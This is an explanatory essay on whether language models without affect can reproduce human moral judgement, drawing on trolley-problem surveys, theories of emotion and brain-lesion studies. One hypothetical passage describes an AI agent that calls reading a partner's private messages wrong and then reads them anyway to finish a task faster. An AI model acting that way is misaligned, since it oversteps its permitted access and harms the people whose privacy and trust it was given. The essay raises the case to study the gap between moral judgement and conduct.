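# Whether Affect-Free Systems Can Reproduce Human Moral Judgement

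## What it would mean to reproduce human moral judgement

Moral judgement is the sorting of actions, people and policies into right and wrong, or better and worse. People have long disputed how far it depends on affect, which means felt or bodily states that are pleasant or unpleasant and more or less aroused, including emotions and moods. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement depends on affect, while rationalists hold that reason can produce it without affect. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have given the dispute a new test case. Most people assume that these models feel nothing, yet they give moral verdicts on request that often match people's. An affect-free system is one that people assume has no affect, even if it can write about affect. That assumption could be wrong for some models, but researchers can study which judgements a model reproduces, and how,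 without settling the question.

Much of the discussion has centred on two hypothetical cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone nearby can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) reported that most people approve of throwing the switch but reject pushing the stranger, although both actions kill one person and save five.

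The claim that most people would not push holds in only some samples. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gathered answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to throw the switch and 51% chose to push. The visitors were volunteers, and roughly a third of them were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also point to evidence that acceptance of the push has risen over the decades, to between 45 and 60% among people born after 1990. In all 42 countries, though, more people accepted the switch than the push. That gap, 30 points on average, is a more stable target for a model than either percentage.

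Philosophers first tried to explain such gaps with principles. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) introduced the case of a runaway tram whose driver must choose a track, and compared it with that of a judge who could calm a murderous mob by framing an innocent man. Foot argued that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to give aid. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one man to aid others.

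In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replied with the case of a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody, yet it seems that he may turn the trolley. Perhaps, then, permissibility depends on whether the agent uses the victim. Thomson's test for this is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, and ask whether the agent could still save the five. The bystander could, but a surgeon who plans to cut up one healthy patient for organs could not. Thomson also described a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the one person stops the trolley. The agent needs the victim in this case, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley.

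The answers that Awad and colleagues collected fit that discomfort. Acceptance in the loop case averaged 72%, nine points below the switch and 21 above the footbridge. If using a person were the whole explanation, the loop case should have come out close to the footbridge. (Many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or merely foreseen, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

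Greene and co-authors concluded that no consistent and readily accessible set of principles captures what people say about these cases. They proposed that people's verdicts differ because the thought of pushing someone to his death engages the emotions more than the thought of throwing a switch. This is now the usual explanation, and it became part of a dual-process theory in which quick emotional responses compete with slower reasoning. In their 2001 paper, they did not claim that emotion alone determines the verdicts, and they took no position on which verdicts are correct.

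### The argument from missing affect

If pushing is judged worse because it feels worse, a prediction about machines seems to follow:

1. People judge the push worse than the switch at least partly because pushing feels worse.
2. A language model has no feelings.
3. So a language model will not judge the push worse than the switch.

The same reasoning applies to every affect-dependent distinction, meaning any pair of cases that people judge differently at least partly because the cases feel different. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (Seeamber and Badea, 2023) describes a broader debate about whether machines' "incapacity to care" limits their moral decision-making.

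The argument is invalid without a further premise, that affect is the only way to make the distinction. By analogy, a cook with no sense of smell cannot find a cheese revolting, but can learn from other people's complaints which cheeses they find revolting and sort a new delivery accordingly. Smell explains why the complaints exist, but that doesn't mean everyone who uses them must be able to smell.

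Human writing could serve a language model in the same way. People who feel horror at one killing and regret at another write about the two differently in novels, court reports, advice columns and forum arguments. A system that learns the patterns in that writing could pick up the distinction without having the feelings, even if no one had stated a principle behind it. This matters because philosophers have had trouble stating one.

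Some evidence suggests that models do pick up patterns of this sort. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added an emotion to a moral situation and asked seven models to rate the situation's acceptability from 1 to 7. In the paper's leading illustration, words about feeling were enough to shift the rating, with pride and fear moving it in opposite directions. In *AI Psychometrics*, several models completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey of which moral concerns people find important. The models put more stress on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. Psychologists often link purity to disgust, so if missing affect weakened a model's moral concerns, purity should have been among the first to drop out, yet these models overstated it. However, the questionnaire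 measures general concerns, and a model could endorse purity in general while missing the particular cases that people recognize through disgust.

A weaker form of the missing premise is harder to dismiss. Perhaps there are other ways to draw the distinction, but they work badly on cases that people have written little about. The trolley cases are a poor test of this because people have written so much about them, including the usual answers. A better test would use a new pair of cases that feel different to people but that nobody has yet discussed. The weaker premise is a claim about how well models generalise, and only experiments can settle it.

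A third version concerns action. *When Push Comes to Shove* argues that the judgements that move people to act are embodied and do not come from reasoning, and it cites the trolley cases as initial evidence. If this is right about people, a system without a body might still give the same verdict as a human, but it would be doubtful whether the verdict moved it to act.

### Four meanings of "reproduce"

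These versions of the premise differ over what a machine would fail to reproduce. The word can mean at least four things:

1. Same average verdicts: over a whole set of cases, the system's ratings agree on average with people's.
2. Same distinctions: where people judge two cases differently, the system does too, in the same direction and by a similar amount.
3. Same process: the system reaches its verdict through the same kind of steps as a person.
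4. Same effect on conduct: the verdict prompts or restrains the system's own actions as it would a person's.

A system can match people's average moral rating without reproducing the distinctions they make. Suppose that people rate two acts for wrongness from 0 to 10. They give a 2 to taking a colleague's lunch from the office fridge by mistake and an 8 to taking it on purpose. A system that rates both acts 5 matches the human average exactly, but it misses the effect of intent, which is the reason to compare the two acts.

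The same failure is harder to see in real tests. If ten of a test's 100 cases depend on how the case feels, a system that gets only those ten wrong still agrees with people 90% of the time. Conversely, two groups can draw the same distinctions but differ in their average verdicts. People in different countries, for example, rank the switch, loop and footbridge cases in the same order but accept each sacrifice at quite different rates.

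*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether a model's judgements were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

Even if a system's moral verdicts matched people's perfectly, that would not show that it reached them in the same way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and that would not make it competent at mathematics. The analogy is imperfect, because arithmetic has agreed right answers and many moral questions do not, but it does show that predicting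 a judgement and making one are different tasks.

If feeling is one of the steps by which people reach a moral verdict, an affect-free system by definition cannot go through all the same steps, whatever verdicts it reaches. It may still go through steps that do a similar job, for instance by representing how frightening or cruel an act is and basing its verdict partly on that representation.

Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on them, and they hold that the first does not predict the second in language models. A model might tell a user that reading a partner's private messages is wrong, and then, working as an agent with access to an email account, read them to finish a task faster. In people, guilt or dread may help bring their behaviour into line with their judgement. Whether training can do this without those emotions matters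 in practice to anyone who lets a model act unsupervised.

### How developers train a language model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts each number very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

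At this stage, the model learns patterns in moral reactions the same way it learns patterns in spelling, without anyone telling it that anything is morally wrong. A text might begin "He shoved the stranger off the bridge, and the people watching were". Over many texts of this kind, a model that gives "horrified" a higher probability than "delighted" will receive smaller penalties, so training favours parameters that produce that ordering.

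The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on examples of good replies so that it produces similar ones. They also have people or other AI systems pick the better of two replies, and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This often involves a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those choices. Some of the post-training data consists of moral labels, meaning human verdicts, ratings or preferences about conduct.

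An assistant's answer to the footbridge case therefore has at least two human sources, the text and the labels. The developer may also have trained it to decline such questions or to set out both sides. A refusal to endorse the push could therefore reflect company policy, in which case it is poor evidence about affect. Testing models from before and after post-training can help with this problem. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, for example, covers both base models and models tuned for dialogue. Neither stage of training requires the model to feel anything, though this description doesn't rule out that it does.

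### An order for testing a model

Before asking whether a model draws a moral distinction that depends on affect, researchers need evidence that the distinction does depend on affect in humans, and some idea of how much. If that evidence is weak, a model's success without affect shows little.

The stability of the model's answers also matters. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Newer models may be steadier, but each one has to be checked, because a 30-point gap between two cases can't be attributed to a moral difference between them if new labels can produce a gap of the same size.

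Once the answers are stable, the judge can compare distinctions pair by pair, and should use cases that are new to the model. Kilov and colleagues show that the choice of cases can change the result. They asked six models and a group of lay people to analyse 12 published moral vignettes, and had 590 other people compare the answers two at a time. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of five measures, and several did better. The researchers then used 12 unpublished stories that avoided morally loaded wording and included irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered morally.

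The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the second experiment changed both the novelty of the cases and how they were presented, so it cannot show which change made the models do worse. The human answers were also the best the researchers had received for each vignette, so the models were held to a higher standard than the average person's answers. Even so, the design is worth copying. Feeling may be part of how people notice what matters in an untidy situation, and a tidy dilemma cannot test this because it already states what matters.

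It is worth looking inside the model for the process only after that, since there is little point in explaining a distinction the model does not reliably draw. A separate test of conduct should come last, giving the model tools and a task in which the wrong act would be useful, and recording what it does.

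## Deciding what counts as affect

Whether a language model is affect-free depends partly on which theory of emotion is used. Suppose a model reads about a mugging and represents it as unexpected, harmful and deliberate. Some psychologists would say it has taken the step that produces anger in people. Others would say it has only applied a concept and lacks the bodily component of anger.

Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report substantial agreement that an emotional episode has several components: an appraisal of the situation, a readiness to act, changes in the body, expression in the face and voice, and a subjective feeling. But psychologists disagree about which of these are essential and which trigger the others. Two families of theory matter most here because they differ over what a system trained on text would lack.

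### Emotion as appraisal

Magda Arnold in 1960 and Richard Lazarus in 1966 developed appraisal theory to explain why the same event can make one person angry and another sad. They proposed that a person's reaction depends on how they evaluate the event. In *Appraisal theories of emotion* (2013), Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being. This meaning depends on the person's concerns, which include needs, attachments, values, goals and beliefs. For example, a cancelled football match frustrates a player and pleases a neighbour who wanted a quiet afternoon.

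Most appraisal theorists agree on a core list of checks: whether an event bears on a concern, whether it helps or obstructs that concern, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and whether the person can do anything about it. Some add novelty, fairness and compatibility with norms. Klaus Scherer also proposes that the checks deliver their first results in sequence, starting with novelty, then whether the thing is pleasant in itself, then whether it helps or obstructs the person's goals, and later coping and social and personal standards. In his account, the checks can run at the same time, and they run again as the situation changes.

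The pattern of results is supposed to determine the emotion. Theorists differ over details, but typical patterns look like this:

| Check | Anger | Guilt | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unpleasant in itself? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, strongly |
| Who caused it? | Someone else, often on purpose | Oneself | Matters little |
| Can one do anything about it? | Yes, by confronting the person | Often, by making amends | Yes, by getting away |
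| Does it breach a standard? | Usually a shared norm | One's own standards | Not necessarily |

Appraisal need not be deliberate or verbal. According to Moors and colleagues, a person can work out the values on the spot, recall a stored appraisal of something similar, or respond to a raw sensation such as the ground shaking. The information can take almost any form, including propositions, so this account does not rule out appraisal by a machine that reads text.

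Appraisal theorists disagree about how appraisal produces the rest of an emotion. Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (2014), distinguishes two versions. In Lazarus's version, the results of appraisal combine into a theme such as danger or loss, the theme determines a specific emotion such as fear, and the emotion produces the other components. In Scherer's version, each result separately changes the person's body, expression and readiness to act, and the emotion is whatever combination emerges. There could then be as many emotions as there are combinations, most of them unnamed.

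Both versions treat appraisal as a cause of the emotional episode and as part of it. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, offers an analogy for how these apparently incompatible roles can fit together: water causes a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. Other theorists, including Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, have dropped the causal claim and treat appraisals as a description of what a feeling contains. Moors finds this puzzling because some mental process must still carry the features of the situation into the feeling.

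Whether appraisal only causes emotion or is also a component of it affects how one describes a machine. If appraisal is only a cause, a system could appraise an event without having any emotion. If it is also a component, the same system has one part of an emotional episode and lacks the others. Moors adds that the usual criteria for calling an episode emotional are matters of degree, so drawing a sharp line involves a choice. On either view, appraisal alone would not be affect in the sense of a felt or bodily state.

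### Emotion as construction

James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett use the term core affect for the mental representation of bodily changes, which people sometimes experience as pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. Someone dozing after lunch is in a pleasant state of low arousal, and someone waiting for an exam to begin is probably in an unpleasant state of high arousal. Neither state is by itself an emotion such as contentment or fear.

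In Barrett's theory, core affect becomes an emotion when the brain uses past experience to interpret it. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), call this step conceptualization. Someone can experience the same racing heart as a symptom of illness, a feeling of being wound up, or fear. They can also experience it as a property of something else, as when another person seems nasty. Attention helps select which memories and sensations enter the interpretation.

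Language matters because instances of the same emotion vary so much. An angry person may shout, go silent or smile coldly, and their body may respond differently each time. Lindquist and colleagues propose that the word "anger" helps people group these varied instances into one category, much as words do for other abstract categories.

Appraisal theorists accept that people often label their emotions, but deny that having an emotion requires a label. In a reply published with the article, Scherer objected that requiring a conceptual act would exclude emotional episodes in animals, children who cannot yet speak, and adults who do not conceptualize what they feel. In another reply, Paul Smaldino and Jeffrey Schank doubted that language largely drives emotion categories, because even animals without language benefit from recognizing emotional cues quickly.

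### One broken promise, two accounts

Ines is in hospital after an operation. Her friend Karl has promised to visit at three o'clock and does not come. At five she learns that he stayed at a barbecue. An appraisal theorist might describe her afternoon as follows:

1. By twenty past three, Karl's absence is unexpected, and Ines pays attention to it.
2. An empty chair is not unpleasant in itself, but she wanted company, so his absence obstructs a concern.
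3. She doesn't know the cause. Karl may have had an accident, and while that is uncertain she is worried.
4. His message supplies the cause. He could have come and chose not to.
5. He has broken a promise, which breaches a norm that she holds.
6. She cannot get the afternoon back, but she can confront him. Together these results produce anger, with an urge to reproach him and changes in her body.

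If Karl's train had been cancelled, the fourth step would have given a different result, and Ines would probably have felt disappointed. Karl may run the same checks, find that he was the cause, and feel guilty. A nurse who hears the story has lost nothing, but may value kept promises enough to be indignant.

A constructionist would begin with Ines's body. She is sore and tired, her stomach is tight, and her pulse rises whenever someone passes the door. This is unpleasant core affect, which she could still interpret in several ways, including as pain or a side effect of her medication. When the message arrives, her brain draws on earlier occasions when people let her down, and on what she has learned to call anger. The discomfort becomes anger at Karl, and Karl seems selfish. With other memories or another vocabulary, the discomfort might have become hurt, or she might have decided that she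 was just exhausted. She forms her judgement that Karl did wrong in the same way, by combining an unpleasant state with a concept of what a promise requires.

The two accounts differ when a drug has raised Ines's pulse before she hears anything from Karl. A constructionist expects that this arousal can become part of an episode of anger. An appraisal theorist gives her evaluation of what Karl did the leading role, but also allows bodily changes to affect later appraisals. The accounts are therefore closer than these descriptions suggest, and Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, set out to combine an appraisal theory with Russell's.

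### What measurements of brain and body show

Much of the evidence comes from brain imaging. In a meta-analysis, Lindquist and colleagues pooled 240 comparisons between an emotional and a neutral condition from 91 studies of healthy adults published between 1993 and 2007. The comparisons covered anger, sadness, fear, disgust and happiness. They analysed feeling an emotion separately from perceiving it in others because, as Lindquist explains in the *Supplementary Materials*, mixing the two could have hidden a link between an emotion and a brain region.

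They challenged the idea that each emotion has its own place in the brain, such as fear in the amygdala and disgust in the anterior insula. They found that every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala responded more consistently to other people's fear than to their other emotions, but it showed no such consistency when participants felt fear themselves. Activity there was more likely when they felt disgust. The left anterior insula was most likely to be active when they felt anger. Regions involved in memory, language and attention were also more active in emotional than in neutral conditions, as constructionists would expect.

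In his reply, Stephan Hamann cited his 2010 meta-analysis with Katherine Vytal, which found that brain activity could distinguish every pair of the same five emotions. The findings conflicted partly because Vytal and Hamann compared emotions two at a time, while Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the other four. Hamann also noted that imaging shows which regions are active during an emotion, but not which are necessary for it.

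In another reply, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued that the test was too strict. Broca's area is specialized for language but also helps prepare movements. A region might likewise contribute to disgust in one network and do something else in another, so researchers should look for distinctive networks.

Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, looked for patterns of this wider kind in 148 studies with 2,159 participants. Their statistical model used the locations of brain activity reported in a study to predict which of the five emotions the study had targeted. They tested it only on studies it had not been fitted to. Its accuracy averaged 66%, against 20% by chance, and ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear.

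Studies of different emotions often used different materials. For instance, 90% of fear studies used pictures, but only half of sadness studies did. Accuracy was still 61% after the team controlled for how each study induced the emotion. The patterns ran across many brain systems, so the result is evidence against each emotion having its own brain region, but it supports some difference between emotions. It does not show that the brain itself sorts emotions into these five kinds. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) points out that researchers using such methods usually choose the categories first, then stimuli that separate them well.

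None of this evidence distinguishes between appraisal and construction theories. Lindquist and colleagues set appraisal models aside because few studies had tested them in the brain. Scherer replied that appraisal theories had never required a separate brain centre for each emotion, so the findings fit his theory as well as theirs. Wager and colleagues describe their results as consistent with both approaches.

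Bodily measurements challenge some appraisal theories more than others. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a "fingerprints hypothesis", that each emotion has a diagnostic pattern of activity in the nerves that control the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Theorists who treat appraisal as a cause of emotion often assume this. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, Siegel and colleagues could not confirm in a meta-analysis that different emotions produce distinct patterns of this activity. Their result is harder to reconcile with a theory that gives anger one fixed set of responses than with Scherer's, which allows a great many combinations.

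Appraisal theory also has evidence behind it. Scherer cites recordings of electrical brain activity in which the checks for novelty, pleasantness and goals occurred in the predicted order. Moors and colleagues cite Imada and Ellsworth (2011), who found that Japanese participants were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans more often blamed others and felt anger. This fits the claim that judging who is responsible helps determine the emotion, although a constructionist could attribute the difference to the concepts each culture teaches.

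Both sides make central claims that are hard to test. Moors concedes that nobody can observe appraisal directly, and that most appraisal theorists do not consider it a necessary cause of the other components of emotion. Scherer thinks no evidence could refute Barrett's idea of a conceptual act. Anyone assessing a language model should therefore avoid a test whose meaning depends on one theory being true.

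### Does each kind of wrong have its own emotion?

The dispute matters for morality because some psychologists have tied particular emotions to particular kinds of wrong. One proposal, the CAD hypothesis, links contempt to failures of duty or respect within a community, anger to violations of individual rights, and disgust to violations of purity. Moral foundations theory, on which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based, also treats disgust as the characteristic emotion of purity. This is why purity looked like the first concern an affect-free system would lose.

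Cameron, Lindquist and Gray (2015), in *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions*, found little support for specific links of this kind. Without denying that emotion and morality are connected, they argued that apparent matches could arise from features that emotions and moral violations share, such as unpleasantness, arousal and overlapping concepts. For example, people's concept of disgust includes contamination, and so do many of the stories researchers use to represent impurity. A high disgust rating may reflect the wording of the story more than a special emotional response to impurity.

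*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports a study in which participants rated 40 scenarios, half of which the researchers expected to seem immoral and half moral. The more disgusting, angering, saddening or frightening a scenario was, the more immoral people judged it. General unpleasantness could produce all four correlations. However, a test that mixes good and bad acts cannot rule out a narrower link, in which disgust separates purity violations from other wrongs.

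Such a link is hard to isolate because moral violations overlap. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* notes that acts people judge to breach one moral norm often seem to breach others too, though "impure but harmless" acts may be exceptions. A researcher who compares incest with theft changes the harm, the strangeness and the emotion at once.

Moral foundations theorists reply that the constructionists have attacked a stricter theory than theirs. Their own lists put anger under both care and fairness, so they never reserved one emotion for each foundation. They also don't regard the foundations as isolated mental modules. On their view, purity violations could evoke disgust more often than other wrongs do, without always evoking it or being the only wrongs that evoke it. They also argue that a general bad feeling cannot explain why people treat some kinds of wrong differently from others.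 For instance, intent seems to matter less when people judge impurity than when they judge harm.

This resembles the argument over brain regions, in which the evidence counted against an exclusive link but not against a looser preference. Appraisal offers a third explanation. *Justifications of emotional responses to eliciting situations* (2022) tested the CAD hypothesis and found that people's evaluations of a situation explained their moral emotions more reliably than the type of situation did. People nearly always evaluate some situations the same way, which could make a link between a type of wrong and an emotion look fixed.

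### What a text-trained system would lack

Programs could compute appraisals before large language models existed. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one called EMA, which updates an emotional state by tracking threats, progress towards goals, and differences between expected and actual events. The state then affects whether the program keeps, changes or abandons a goal. Li and colleagues state that building emotional states into a system this way does not imply that the system feels them.

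A language model could extract similar information from the story of Ines and Karl. The text states who broke the promise and why, and the model can infer what Ines wanted. But it may lack concerns of its own. Ines evaluates the afternoon by what it means for her, and the nurse evaluates it by a value she holds, whereas a model may only be working out what the event means to them. Post-training can make a model favour honesty consistently, but it is unclear whether this gives the model a value in the relevant sense, because appraisal theorists define concerns as things an individual cares about.

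On an appraisal theory, a text-trained system should do well when the text contains the relevant facts. If the story replaces the barbecue with a cancelled train, the model should assign Karl less blame and describe Ines as disappointed instead of angry. It should do this even for an unfamiliar story, if it identifies the cause, the intention and the norm. Errors should be more common when people's appraisals depend on a sight or smell that the text barely describes, so some disgust cases are a harder test than broken promises.

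Constructionists would say the same system has many emotion concepts and the words that help to form them. It would lack core affect, although their definition leaves some room for argument. Lindquist and colleagues say that a person can have core affect without a functioning peripheral nervous system, as long as earlier experience has left representations of bodily states in the brain. Mog Stapleton, replying to them, asked whether core affect is the feeling, the representation or the bodily state itself. Even if a representation were enough, an emotion vector inside a model might not qualify, because the model would have learned it from people's descriptions of their bodies, and the vector would not track what was good or bad for any body of the model's own.

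The constructionist account suggests that such a system would give conventional answers in typical cases, and that its judgements might follow neater patterns than people's do. If the link between purity and disgust is stronger in people's writing than in their reactions, a model trained on that writing could exaggerate it. Its judgements should also lack the variation that comes from a judge's own hunger, pain or fatigue, unless the prompt mentions them. Lindquist and colleagues also treat affect as something that directs attention, so the system might overlook a morally important detail that a person would notice because it was upsetting. Some models did miss such details in the untidy stories that Kilov and colleagues used, but weaknesses in reading or reasoning could also explain this.

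The theories also bear on the common guess that a system without emotion will accept more harm in sacrificial dilemmas to save more people. That guess relies on the dual-process theory, in which emotion competes with reasoning. Lindquist and colleagues question whether the two compete, because they think affect and attention work together to produce a decision. On their view, removing affect could make someone worse at weighing any consideration, rather than better at calculating. Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that learned bodily signals help to steer choices, raises the same possibility, which researchers can examine by studying patients with brain damage.

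## What brain damage shows about emotion in moral judgement

The neurologist Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis, set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994), to explain why some people with brain damage reason well but decide badly. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a tight stomach, and the brain links that reaction to that kind of choice. When a similar choice comes up later, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region at the lower middle of the frontal lobes, helps to bring the reaction back. The body may react again, or the brain may only simulate the reaction. Either way, the option feels bad, and the person tends to drop it before working through its consequences. For example, a woman whose cousin has twice failed to repay her may feel uneasy as soon as he mentions money. Without the unease, she could still list the reasons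 for and against a third loan, but nothing would push her towards an answer.

The best-known evidence comes from a card game with four decks, two of which pay well but lose money overall. In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even when they could not yet explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks.

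Doctors had described similar patients long before. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, retell the case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove a metal bar through the front of his brain. Gage had been known for his moderate habits. He recovered his speech but became insolent and unreliable. In 1975, Blumer and Benson described dramatic personality changes in several patients with damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount that standard tests found little or no loss of intellect that could explain these patients' terrible decisions.

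Some patients with brain damage could reason and knew the moral rules, but their emotional responses were blunted. They seemed to offer a natural test of whether moral judgement needs emotion. If emotion helps to cause moral judgements, these patients should judge some cases abnormally, whereas their judgements should be normal if people judge first and feel afterwards.

### Six patients and fifty scenarios

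Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients who had acquired damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults. They compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage outside the areas thought to matter for emotion. The six patients had IQs between 84 and 143 and normal mood, but all of them sweated abnormally little in response to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in everyday life, and found severe impairment in five patients and milder impairment in the sixth.

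Each participant read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, 11 were "impersonal" moral scenarios, such as the switch case, and 21 were "personal" ones, such as the footbridge case. Ten other people rated how emotional the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The impersonal actions averaged 3.0 and the personal ones 5.9.

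The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, but the vmPFC patients accepted the proposed act more often in the personal ones. The whole difference came from 13 "high-conflict" scenarios, which set harm to someone against the welfare of a larger number of people, such as smothering a baby to save a group. In each of the 13, a larger share of the vmPFC patients than of either comparison group accepted the act. In the other eight, "low-conflict" scenarios, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost nobody in the comparison groups accepted the act, and the vmPFC patients also rejected all eight acts.

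Koenigs and co-authors reported the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a yes are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3. On the high-conflict scenarios, the vmPFC patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) later reported in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that the vmPFC patients said yes 70.5% of the time on average, which is odds of about 2.4. Dividing by 4.7 gives the healthy group odds of about 0.51, or a probability of roughly 34%. The patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

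The low-conflict result limits how large a role emotion can be given in moral judgement. Raters found the low-conflict and high-conflict acts about equally emotional, yet patients with blunted emotions still rejected the low-conflict ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms they still knew, one against harming people and one in favour of the greatest total welfare. Following these norms gives the normal answer in the low-conflict scenarios, but in the high-conflict scenarios the norms conflict, and the patients lack the feeling that deters other people from doing harm. This explanation is incomplete, because someone with two conflicting norms and no feeling about either could just as well follow the norm against harm. It also requires the assumption that the appeal of saving more people survives the brain damage better than the aversion to harm does.

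### Replications and failed attempts to harm

*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients accepted more personal violations and did so more quickly, but they answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas much as the healthy group did. Their speed would make sense if healthy people have to overcome an aversion before accepting such a violation.

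*A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues, 2010) looked for that aversion by measuring skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become more active. Healthy people showed a response before they endorsed a personal violation, and those with stronger responses gave fewer utilitarian answers. The vmPFC patients again endorsed more violations, but showed no such response beforehand. This is good evidence that a bodily reaction was missing. However, skin conductance measures arousal and cannot show what the arousal is about, and the link within the healthy group is only a correlation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) also cites *Harming kin to save strangers* (Thomas, Croft and Tranel, 2011) as evidence that vmPFC patients more readily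 endorse harming one person to benefit several.

Young and colleagues (2010) asked about intentions instead of sacrificial dilemmas. Suppose a cook stirs white powder into a guest's coffee, believing it is poison, but it is sugar and the guest is fine. Most people condemn the cook for trying to kill someone. Patients with vmPFC damage on both sides largely ignored the intention and judged by the outcome, even treating a failed murder attempt as permissible. The researchers had predicted this, because such patients have particular trouble reacting emotionally to things they have to infer, such as an intention.

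The distinction between attempted murder and harmlessly sweetening a drink therefore seems to depend partly on affect, at least in people. This is surprising, because the law states the distinction and the patients had presumably heard of attempted murder. If explicit norms were enough for vmPFC patients to handle the low-conflict scenarios, they should have been enough here too. Perhaps the patients knew the norm but did not recognize that it applied to the story.

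### Whether the damage removes emotion, and only emotion

These results show that emotion shapes moral judgement only if the damage removed emotion and left everything else relevant intact. Behaviour in the ultimatum game gives reason to doubt that it removed emotion. In this game, one player offers a share of some money, and the other either accepts it or refuses, in which case neither gets anything (Frith and Singer, 2008, *The role of social cognition in decision making*). Most people refuse offers below a third of the total, even though refusing costs them money. If they refuse out of anger at unfairness, people with blunted emotions should accept more low offers. But Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that vmPFC patients refused more of them.

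Koenigs and co-authors reply that the damage weakens social emotions such as compassion and guilt, but also leaves patients short-tempered when someone provokes them directly. A hypothetical story about strangers evokes compassion, while a stingy offer of real money provokes anger. Relatives describe vmPFC patients as more irritable than before, so the reply is plausible. It also means that these patients are not affect-free, because they have lost some emotional responses and kept or even gained others. A researcher who can appeal to either change could explain almost any result afterwards.

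It is also uncertain how much empathy people lose after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025), 28 patients with vmPFC damage rated their own empathy about as highly as healthy people rated theirs. Such patients often lack insight into their condition, so their relatives may be better judges. The six patients in the 2007 experiment all had marked deficits in social emotion, but other people with damage in the same region may not.

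The exact site of the damage also matters. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) describes a task in which 25 patients could rest or exert physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. On average, they put in less effort for the other person than the comparison groups did. However, damage nearer the middle of the brain made people less helpful, while damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients whose lesions lay elsewhere. A small group's average could therefore depend on where its members' lesions happened to be.

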